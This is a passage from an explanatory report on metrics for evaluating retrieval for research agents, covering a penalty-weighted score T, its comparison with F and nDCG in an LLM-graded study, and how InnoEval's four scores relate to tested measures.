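The setting α controls the penalty for irrelevant documents and has nothing to do with the α in α-nDCG. The fraction at the end is 1 minus the precision, so T is a weighted sum of the raw count and the precision, less a constant. These are the results for the four invented pipelines:

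| Pipeline | T at α = 0.5 | T at α = 0.9 | T at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 4.75 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Padded | 4.63 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| Narrow | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Single | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

T puts Broad ahead of Padded at every setting here, but at 0.95 the penalty is so heavy that Single comes first.

To test T, Schwartz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer questions using the top K documents and grade each answer from 1 to 5 against one written from all the relevant documents. T predicted the grades about as well as F (a general form of F1 with adjustable weights), even though F uses the true number of relevant documents. T was better than F on scientific abstracts from arXiv and worse on web search questions. nDCG usually did worse than both, except on arXiv when K was several times the number of relevant documents.

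The comparison gives T and F an advantage over nDCG, because for each group of questions the researchers used the α that gave the highest correlation. An evaluator would have to choose α before seeing any answers. The questions also had only 2 to 15 relevant documents each, far fewer than a broad literature review would have.

The researchers also estimated the number of relevant documents by counting those in the top 2K results. When K was large, F calculated with this rough estimate sometimes predicted the grades better than F calculated with the true number. They suggest that relevant documents near the top are more useful to the writer than those further down. Someone evaluating a research agent on the open web could make the same estimate by labelling twice as many results as the agent reads.

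### Which InnoEval scores have a test behind them

None of these studies calculated the four scores that Qiao and colleagues defined for InnoEval. Two of the four have close relatives that researchers have compared with answers or reports:

| InnoEval score | Closest measure tested | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance density | Precision | 0.58 on average, with the accuracy of short answers |
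| Topic coverage | Subtopic recall | 0.22 to 0.49, with nugget coverage on complex requests |
| Diversity | None | Unknown |
| Quality | None | Unknown |

Relevance density has the strongest support, since it is precision with a strict threshold. But the evidence comes mostly from short questions, and relevance-based nDCG barely predicted nugget coverage on individual complex requests. The support for topic coverage is less direct because it comes from subtopic recall, which counts facts instead of words.

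The results for α-nDCG don't apply to InnoEval's diversity, because α-nDCG rewards only required facts, while InnoEval's diversity rewards any new topic word. The quality score also differs from UDCG, although the SciAtlas paper describes the score as a measure of "overall usefulness". The score is a grader's opinion of the source, whereas UDCG is based on how a model behaves when it reads a passage.

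An evaluator could test all four scores by giving the same writing model several retrieved sets for each request and comparing the reports it writes for that request. Broad and Padded would make a good first pair. Padded, which adds 20 papers on medicine and economics, has the higher diversity score. If that score predicts better reports, the wildfire report written from Padded should be better than the one written from Broad.
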